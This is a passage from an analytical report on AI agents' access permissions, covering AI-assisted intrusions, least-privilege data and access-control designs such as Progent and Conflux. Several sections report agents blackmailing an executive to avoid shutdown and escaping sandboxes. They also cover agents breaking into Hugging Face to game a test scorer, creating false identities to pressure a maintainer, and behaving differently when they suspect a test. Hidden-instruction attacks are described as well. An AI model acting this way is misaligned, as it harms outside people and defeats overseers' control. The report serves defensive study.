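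Zero Energy's machines had software to block suspicious activity, but no human or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. The lack of responders would be realistic for a small water utility where nobody examines the logs, but 15 hours could be enough for a company with an alert security team to notice the intrusion and stop it.

Zorz lists other limits. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on.

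Some of the simplifications may have made the test harder than a real intrusion. Zero Energy had no real users and no clutter left over from old projects. Real companies have users and clutter, including leftovers like the ones that let intruders into Microsoft and Klue.

The tests also leave out most of triage. The models knew from the start which systems to control and only had to work out how to reach them. An intruder with access to a company's mail has to decide which of thousands of messages matter, and the evidence that AI can do that comes from the misuse cases.

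### When more targets become worth pursuing

Cheaper labour lets intruders be less selective. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of human work at $100 an hour, so a target has to be worth at least $10,000. If AI does 85% of the work, the remaining 15 hours cost $1,500. With another $200 for computing, the target only has to be worth $1,700. A team with 1,000 hours to spend could pursue 66 targets instead of ten. These figures are invented and ignore failed attempts, but Anthropic also concludes that automation makes previously marginal targets worthwhile.

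AI therefore makes triage easier but less necessary. It can sort far more material, but an intruder who can pursue 66 targets doesn't have to identify the best ten. Ordinary companies that intruders would once have passed over as unimportant can no longer count on being left alone.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the AI companies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations in several sectors described incidents involving software that runs AI agents through an attack, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that these systems work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little, but exploit no new kinds of weakness. This fits the judgement in NCSC's *The impact of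 AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals.

The agency told defenders that current AI attack systems are noisy and easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. For now, they are more useful to criminals who want to act quickly than to spies who need to stay hidden for a long time.

Much of the noise intruders make comes from failed attempts, such as probing closed systems or testing passwords that no longer work. An agent with permission to read most of a company's files would make few failed requests, so an intruder who hijacked it could sort the company's records quietly and with little effort.

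## AI agents inside an organization: what they can reach and how it goes wrong

An intruder who hijacks an AI agent starts with whatever the agent can reach, so the danger depends heavily on what companies let agents read. Companies often let an agent act with an employee's permissions, and there is now some data on how much of their access employees leave unused. In several incidents in 2026, agents also went well beyond their tasks without being hijacked. These incidents are serious, but most are weaker evidence about broad read access than they may seem.

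### How much access agents inherit

In March 2026, the security companies Oso and Cyera published the *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, which covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of these permissions. They opened only 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. About 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

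The study behind the 96% figure counts a permission as fully used if the worker uses it once, so someone who can read 1,000 documents and reads one has used 100% of that permission. The figure is therefore a poor measure of breadth of access. The 9% figure is more relevant to an agent that reads widely, since it implies that an agent with a typical employee's permissions could read about 11 times as many sensitive records as the employee had opened.

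Many of the unused permissions belong to people who never open the application. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only four in 100 workers took any action, and those four used 17% of their permissions. Multiplying the two gives about 0.7%, well below the overall figure of 4%, so a few heavily used applications probably raise the total. A company could close many idle accounts without disrupting anyone, but 90 days of inactivity is not enough to identify all of them reliably, because an accountant who uses a system only for the annual accounts would look idle for most of the year.

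Oso and Cyera both sell products for this problem. According to Oso's press release, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), Oso's product narrows agents' permissions and Cyera's controls what data AI can reach. The release's data came from companies that had already invested in such tools, and Oso's chief executive thinks the average company is worse off. That is plausible, but some of these companies may have bought the tools because they had an unusually large problem.

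The study also didn't observe any agents. The press release predicts that agents will use every capability they have, but Oso's report calls its comparison between agents and people illustrative. An agent summarizing the travel policy has no reason to open every customer record. Its unused access becomes dangerous if someone takes control of the agent, or if the agent starts looking for a way around an obstacle.

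An agent's access can also grow after the company installs it. Microsoft (2026) describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants more access than it intended and rarely revisits the decision. Suppose the agent can read 50 systems but needs to make fixes in only two. If the team upgrades the existing role, the agent can change all 50, and so can an intruder who takes over the agent, without having to escalate privileges.

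Microsoft also warns that access that looks low-risk in each system can add up across several systems. A researcher at BeyondTrust, which sells access controls, argues in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that most organizations give agents more access than they realize, because the access builds up through an agent's tools, knowledge sources and identity rather than through one obvious decision.

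Some companies grant deep access deliberately. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Its developers are more productive as a result, and any argument for narrower permissions has to weigh that benefit.

### Three routes to misuse

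An attacker can steal an agent's credential, as in the Salesloft Drift campaign, and use it without involving the agent's AI model. An attacker can also steer the agent through prompt injection, without stealing the credential. Or the agent can exceed its task on its own, with no attacker involved.

| Route | Who chooses what to look for | Whether training the model can help |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen agent credential | The thief | No, because the thief can bypass the model |
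| Prompt injection | The author of the hidden instructions, though the agent may do the searching | Yes, if the model learns to ignore such instructions |
| Exceeding the task unprompted | The agent | Yes, if the model learns to stop at the limits of its task |

Permissions limit the harm in all three cases, as long as the agent or intruder can't get around them. A company that relies on a well-behaved model is still exposed to credential theft, and guarding credentials carefully protects against only that route.

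Surveys suggest that agents overstep their limits fairly often. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers described in Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), about a quarter had seen an agent access data it shouldn't have, and a similar share had seen one connect to a system without security approval.

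The first survey's figure may be higher because it asked about exceeding permissions in general. Zenity, which sells security software for AI, also commissioned that survey. An agent can exceed its "intended" permissions by opening a file that its enforced permissions allow it to open, so many of these respondents may have granted more access than they meant to. Neither survey shows how often an outsider was responsible.

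### Company email in the 2025 experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known early test of whether agents would act against their own company. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80%.

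Knowing about the affair gave the agents power over the executive without any new permission. Broad read access can therefore lead to harm without the usual escalation to an administrator account. But the agents could make the threat only because they also had permission to send email.

These models are now old, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments at the time. The researchers also placed the important messages close together in a small mailbox, so the agents didn't have to find them among thousands of irrelevant ones. The experiments are evidence that those models would misuse damaging information when they came across it, but not that they would search for it.

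### Reaching outside a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic test in which Claude models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. In each case, something outside the sandbox would help the model finish its task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

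Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 were much less likely than Mythos 5 to use credentials or files they found outside a weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

The two sets of figures probably come from the same test. If so, recent models look outside several times as often as they use what they find there. Looking is the earlier stage of a staged intrusion, and it can matter even if the agent goes no further, because the agent may copy a password it has seen into a log or summary.

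The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so 3.1% is not a rate for everyday work. If one ordinary task in 1,000 were comparably tempting, a model that gives in 3.1% of the time would do so in about 31 of every million tasks. That would be rare at a company with a few thousand tasks a month but regular at one with millions. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often ordinary tasks are this tempting.

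### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models at the time on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, but agents reached both the internet and one another through an internal service that supplied software packages.

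The following timeline draws on OpenAI's August technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). A cluster here is a group of servers managed together.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
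| 26 June | They gained administrator rights over the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy activity crashed the service | OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its security evaluations |
| 8 July | They regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
| 10 July | One found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them | |
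| 11 July | They obtained internal credentials and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 12 July | They extended administrator-level access across several clusters | |
| 13 July | They downloaded private source code | Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | After a new alert, OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |

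The agents started with limited access. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for fetching software packages. They later found 14 credentials and used them to get into ordinary user accounts at Hugging Face, which helped them reach its internal systems. There, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. By the end, they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

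They also did a lot of exploring. They used one stolen credential to list about 54 systems it could reach, and OpenAI's timeline for 11 July records a key to the code repositories as "flagged for later use". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping what it could do, not trying to break things. This resembles what human intruders do after gaining a foothold, even though nobody had instructed the agents to break into Hugging Face.

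Narrow permissions did limit access in at least one place. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a temporary credential that let it read information about a single server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Agents running an unreleased research model did most of the damage and got further by other means.

The large number of agents made success more likely. The evaluation organization METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the events of 7–13 July and counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, according to Greenblatt (2026), and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports 70,000 messages.

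Once one agent had posted a credential, every other agent could use it. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a useful credential, the chance that at least one agent would succeed would be 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. A company that assesses its agents one at a time would miss this effect.

A defender would have struggled to predict the agents' motive. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the cheated answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says its own version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to get past, so the effort gained them nothing.

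People who build threat models usually assume that an attacker wants something obviously valuable, such as money or military secrets. Hugging Face could hardly have guessed that a scoring rule in another company's test would make it a target. The difficulty of the tasks was a better warning sign. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

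### The alerts and the response

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

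The tool had already found the right activity, so better detection would not have helped. Testing models by having them attack software is bound to produce suspicious traffic, which probably made the alert easier to dismiss. Companies could easily make the same mistake with an agent whose job involves searching widely.

After the package service crashed, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator rights over it. Responders removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the route they had found and rebuilt the service. Another team had seen an agent using the message board in May, but the leaders of the response didn't understand its significance. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had internet access again.

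The alert that finally exposed the activity came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had read 956 stored secrets in the company's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. The agents had done serious damage in less than half that time, though the response would have been fairly quick for many human intruders. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

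Hugging Face had found the intrusion independently. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses AI to sort through security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the break-in. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests its weekend response had been too slow.

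The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity, finishing in hours what would usually take days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. At that point it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

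noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a later total of roughly 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters of related activity over four and a half days. That averages one action every 22 seconds, though the agents did most of the work in a single day. The number of events is a measure of how busy the agents were and says little about how much harm they did. An investigator would find 6,280 groups far easier to review than 17,600 separate actions, but this would still be too many to read in an afternoon.

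### The UK institute's 122 runs

In the same month, agents that AISI was testing misbehaved without leaving their sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations.

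| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figure of nine runs for Mythos 5. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not independent events. That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, researched its maintainers, and created false identities to pressure one of them into approving the change, but the maintainer refused.

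An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the accounts and files it had left behind and used them as a starting point, as agents at OpenAI did with other agents' work.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, much faster than OpenAI had, but acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It found no real-world harm from the incident.

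The test itself partly explains the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that the agent could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. But the mistake can't explain every case, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

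Other tests had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The first scan found enough signs of internet access to justify a closer look in only 9.2 million of them, so four in 481 million should not be read as a failure rate.

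### Which agents had broad access

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes agents that defeat security controls, as at OpenAI, from agents that misuse access they already have, as at the UK institute. This is a useful distinction for permissions, because a stronger sandbox would have helped OpenAI but not the institute. The access each agent started with also matters:

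| Case | Access at the start | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 email experiments | Read and send company email, in a simulation | Used what they read as a threat |
| Weakened-sandbox tests | A sandbox with deliberate gaps | Sometimes used files or credentials outside it |
| Hugging Face incident | A sandbox and a package service | Defeated controls and used credentials they found |
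| Anthropic's four incidents | The internet, by mistake | Gained access to outside systems |
| UK institute's runs | The internet, on purpose | Targeted real people and organizations |

Only the email experiments gave agents wide access to a company's records, and those were simulated. The UK institute's agents had broad internet access, which let them contact almost anyone but not read private files. The Hugging Face incident is poor evidence that broad read permissions caused the harm, because OpenAI had tried to give its agents very little access.

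The OpenAI incident is better evidence about what capable agents do when they find a stepping stone, since the agents used exposed credentials they came across. Midnight Blizzard and the Drift campaign showed that company mail and customer records contain stepping stones. It is reasonable to worry that an agent with broad read access could find stepping stones there and use them, although none of these incidents shows an agent doing so inside its own company.

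### Whether the results apply to ordinary deployments

One objection is that these incidents happened in tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI and the UK institute turned off filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the most their models could do. The tasks also involved attacking software. A company that uses an agent to answer questions about its expenses policy has little reason to expect the same behaviour.

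There is some evidence for this. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack systems outside its task when it ran with the instructions and software that customers use. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate in the research setup. OpenAI also found that a second model, which customers can use to review risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. A hundredfold difference is too large to dismiss, even though OpenAI produced these results itself and has an interest in reassuring customers.

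Permission requests are an imperfect safeguard. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Many of those requests were surely harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users approved anything dangerous. Agents have caused damage in ordinary use, however. According to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services deleted and recreated a production environment in December 2025 while fixing a minor bug, causing a 13-hour outage. The problem was the depth of the agent's access, since it couldn't have deleted the environment with read-only permissions.

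How far good test results apply outside the test is also hard to know, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voices such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

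Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 10% of cases it thinks are real. The measured rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, while the rate in real use could be 10%. Test recognition probably doesn't explain most of the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox test, because Opus 5.5 scored almost as well as Mythos 5.2 while voicing less suspicion that it was being tested. But a model may suspect a test without saying so.

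An agent that thinks it is in a fictional exercise may also do things it would avoid if it knew real people were involved. The UK institute can't be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real, and the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents wrongly described a simulation. Those incidents may therefore exaggerate how often agents would knowingly harm real people.

Records of agents doing ordinary work would avoid much of this problem, because the agents would have less reason to suspect a test. Many companies don't have such records. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

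## Designing permissions for agents that need to read widely

Tests don't reliably predict how an agent will behave at work, so a company needs permissions that limit the harm if the agent behaves badly. One good starting point is least privilege, a computer security principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Every program and every user should have only the privileges needed to do the job. Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to limit the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and they gave the military's "need to know" rule as an example.

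Least privilege is easy to apply when the job is fixed. A program that prints payslips needs only the salary table and a printer. A general assistant, however, might summarize a contract and look into a late delivery fifteen minutes later. If its job is defined as "answering employees' questions", least privilege lets it read almost everything, but if its job is defined as its current task, its permissions should change several times an hour. Much of the disagreement over agents' permissions is about which definition a company should use.

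Designers can't rely on agents to limit their own access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which agents could pick a more powerful tool than they needed. Six of the 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases.

The other idea is the Chinese Wall, which David Brewer and Michael Nash described in 1989. It makes a person's permissions depend on what they have already read. Brewer and Nash designed it for financial firms whose analysts advise competing clients. The firm sorts its files by client and groups competing clients together. An analyst can open any bank's files first, but then can't open a rival bank's. The analyst can still read an oil company's files, because banks and oil companies don't compete.

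A similar rule could let a support agent read any one customer's contract during a task, but not two. This suits records that are harmless separately but revealing together. In one respect the rule is easier to apply to an agent than to an analyst, who may remember the first bank for years. A company can start an agent's next task with an empty context and lift the restriction, provided the agent hasn't kept notes. But the rule doesn't limit the total number of clients whose files can be read. An analyst facing ten groups of competitors can read the files of ten clients, one from each group. Somebody also has to draw up the groups in advance.

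### Measuring the harm an agent could do

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies from August, defines three measures of an agent's risk:

- Reachable surface: the data and systems open to the agent, what it can do with them, and where it can send information.
- Effective blast radius: the harm that is still possible after enforced controls.
- Maximum completed effect: the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is necessary.

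The guide describes an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies, and that needs independent approval before sending them. Approval limits what the agent can send, but it doesn't undo a sensitive read. By the time the approver sees the draft, the agent has already opened the records, and their contents may have reached its logs, a saved summary or another agent by routes that need no approval. The approver also sees only the finished message, and can't tell from it whether the agent read one case or 4,000.

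A company can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer list. A read-only agent's maximum completed effect therefore includes everything it can read before anyone else has to make a decision. If the agent is following hidden instructions, what it reads may be enough for it to find a valuable target and pursue it through another permitted tool.

An agent's reach can also extend through other agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent that cannot read sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it. A review of only what each agent can read would miss this. Parisel proposes that a company also count the actions of every agent that the first one can influence, for example by writing to a file that another agent reads. This is deliberately cautious because it includes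 routes of influence that may never have been used.

### Redesigning an assistant with 500 sources

Suppose a company's assistant answers employees' questions and has standing read access to 500 sources, such as shared mailboxes, folders and ticket queues. The sources belong to ten areas, including finance, legal and engineering. The assistant can't change any records, and it shares an account with several other programs. It handles 40 tasks a day, and each needs access to about 12 sources for half an hour.

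As things stand, the assistant could read all 500 sources before anyone else had to make a decision. On the earlier assumption of a 0.5% chance per source, there is a 92% chance that at least one contains a stepping stone. The company could make five changes:

| Change | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | Confusion about which program read what | The reading itself | Setup, and a named owner |
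| Short-lived, task-scoped permissions | Reading outside the task, or after it ends | Misuse during the task | Delays and wrong refusals |
| Secrets removed from the index | Most passwords reaching the assistant | Secrets in unusual forms, and sensitive facts | Repeated scans, and some useful records lost |
| A cap of 20 distinct sources per task | A sweep of the whole company in one task | A search spread over many tasks | Incomplete answers to broad questions |
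| Separate approval for new areas | Drift from one area into another | Misuse within an area, and careless approvals | Interruptions |

If the assistant has a separate identity, each task should cover only sources that both the assistant and the person asking may read. Otherwise, if the assistant can read the legal department's files, an employee with no access to them could get their contents by asking. Security researchers call a program that someone exploits in this way a confused deputy. Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's identity the same from task to task and putting time limits on its permissions instead.

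Task-scoped permissions greatly reduce how much is open at any moment. Standing access keeps 500 sources open 24 hours a day, which is 12,000 source-hours. Forty tasks a day, each with 12 sources open for half an hour, come to 240 source-hours, or 98% less. A thief who steals the assistant's credential at night, when no task is running, gets no access. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however it reasons.

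The permissions have to expire automatically. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. Stopping the task doesn't necessarily end access. OpenAI notes that another service may already hold a token that still works.

Deciding which 12 sources a task needs is harder. The employee often won't know, and a fixed list for each type of task will sometimes be wrong. A language model could choose, but *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making such a model more cautious might reduce the unnecessary or sensitive permissions it grants, but it would probably also leave out more that the task needs.

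Removing secrets from the index, the searchable copy of the company's records, lowers the risk for every task. If a scanner finds 90% of the working secrets, the chance of at least one stepping stone among the 500 sources falls from 92% to 22%. This works only if the assistant is limited to the cleaned copy and can't follow a search result to the original ticket, which still contains any password that was in it.

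With a cap of 20 sources per task, an intruder who hijacks one task and picks sources at random has a 9.5% chance of reaching a stepping stone, or 1% if the company has also removed the secrets. But an intruder who hijacks 25 tasks and reads 20 different sources in each would cover all 500, which would bring the chance back to 92%, or 22% without the secrets. The cap slows the intruder and gives the company more opportunities to notice, while removing secrets reduces what an intruder can find even after reading every source.

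The company also has to decide what counts as one source. If a mailbox with 50,000 messages counts the same as a folder with three documents, an intruder will prefer the mailbox. Evaluations of the four enforcement systems described below didn't include a cap of this kind, so its effect on ordinary work is unknown.

Approval for new areas works best if requests are rare. If six of the 40 daily tasks need to enter a new area, the company gets six requests a day, compared with 480 if every source needed separate approval. The owner of the new area is probably a better approver than the employee who set the task, because the employee mostly wants it finished. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because they need to know more than the name of a familiar service.

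The company could borrow from the Chinese Wall model here too. If the assistant can search the public web, the company could remove that ability once the assistant has read both legal and finance records, because a search query can carry information out of the company.

### Systems that enforce the limits

An enforcement system checks an agent's actions with ordinary software outside the AI model. Agents act through tool calls, so a checker can sit between the agent and its tools and block any call that the policy doesn't allow. Hidden instructions may cause the model to attempt a harmful call, but the checker only compares the call with the policy.

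Many agents lack such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited software frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but don't check whether each call is authorized. An agent with a file-reading tool could then open payroll files as easily as the travel policy.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a similar weakness in OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf. An OAuth permission, called a scope, covers a kind of operation, such as listing contacts, regardless of the task. The paper proposes deriving permissions for specific operations from the wording of the task. In the paper's tests, this method allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the wording of a task can be ambiguous, and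 that a manipulated request may cover more than the user intended.

#### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) keeps OAuth's scopes but tries to grant as few as possible. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. A solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, and the user approves any that the agent doesn't already have. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always. The agent never holds the user's real credentials, because MiniScope attaches them to a call only after checking it.

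Working out the smallest set of scopes is difficult. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route in the scope hierarchy. In tests, the best commercial language models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and open models found it 20–34% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading email, but its scopes also allowed it to change and delete email. A company that believes it has installed a read-only agent should therefore check which permissions the agent has.

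MiniScope's solver counts how many kinds of operation a scope allows, which is a poor measure of how many records the agent can reach. Once a user approves reading Gmail, a hijacked agent can read the whole mailbox. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within an approved scope.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they also don't discuss whether there is always a single smallest set of permissions. For example, one permission might allow reading every message in a single folder, and another only the subject lines in all folders. Neither contains the other, so someone has to decide which is the smaller risk.

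#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses narrower rules, which can limit the tool and the details of each call. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. A language model drafts a policy that at first allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to send a summary of recent email on Slack, so the model proposes adding the necessary tools, with a rule that lets the agent read exactly 20 recent messages. One of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider.

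In Progent, a solver compares each proposed policy with the previous one. Progent automatically applies a change that only narrows the policy, but an expansion needs approval. If a hidden instruction leads the model that drafts policies to propose permission to send email, the solver identifies the proposal as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks on agents doing simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. When the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, attacks succeeded only 1% of the time, so most of the protection evidently came from the drafted policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

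These tests used GPT-4o, an old model that was easy to fool. Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 6.8% of the attacks without Progent and 0.5% with it, so a company with a newer model might gain less in absolute terms. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so it would not stop an attack that makes the agent give its user a false answer.

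A more important limit for broad reading is that the AgentDojo runs allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. The runs are good evidence that Progent can block harmful actions, but they don't show whether it can restrict reading without making the agent worse at its tasks. The 20-message rule shows only that a policy could include such a restriction.

#### SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) introduces SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, where central rules apply to every program, whatever it is trying to do. Developers or service providers label each tool by what it acts on, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

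SEAgent keeps a graph of where information has flowed during a task and blocks risky routes. One rule stops an agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. Another blocks any tool above low sensitivity after the agent has retrieved text from an unverified database. The blocked tools could include one for reading, so this rule comes fairly close to the Chinese Wall.

SEAgent assumes that agents "do not escalate privileges unless prompted by external adversarial input". In this year's tests, some agents overreached unprompted, so the assumption is false for at least some agents. SEAgent's rules would still stop an agent that decided by itself to email personal data, because the rules don't depend on the agent's reasons. But SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids, and none of the rules the researchers tested would stop an agent from using a password it found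 in a trusted company record.

SEAgent's rules blocked every attack in AgentDojo, but in a separate test of ordinary tasks they wrongly blocked two. Both times the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would solve this, but that label would also let a hidden instruction in a Wikipedia article past the rule.

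#### Conflux

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) relies on permissions that a company has already set for its people. An agent may take an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take that action. If Ava asks the agent to update a customer record from a report that Ben wrote, both Ava and Ben need permission to update the record. If an outsider's document with hidden instructions influenced the update, Conflux would block it because the outsider has no such permission, without having to recognize the instructions as an attack.

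Each additional author whose documents the agent reads can reduce what the agent may do but never expand it. Suppose each author independently has a 95% chance of holding the permission for some action. After reading documents by five authors, the agent has a 77% chance of still being allowed to take that action. After 50 authors, the chance is about 8%. An agent that reads widely thus loses much of its ability to act. This resembles the Chinese Wall model, although Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compare their rule to a different model from the 1970s.

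The order in which an agent reads and acts matters for the same reason. It may be able to finish an action that needs only Ava's document and then read Ben's for the next one. If it reads both documents first, Conflux may refuse both actions.

Conflux's rule has been proven to prevent escalation, but only if the system correctly records who supplied every input. If Ava copies an outsider's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, Conflux will check only Ava's permissions. A more cautious approach is to count everyone who might have written the information, but this blocked 35 (17%) of 208 simplified cases that Conflux should have allowed, while exact records blocked none.

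The proof covers actions but not reading or messages, which need separate policies. A company would still have to decide what the agent may read.

#### Comparing the results

| System | Who sets the policy | Where it is enforced | Security result | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
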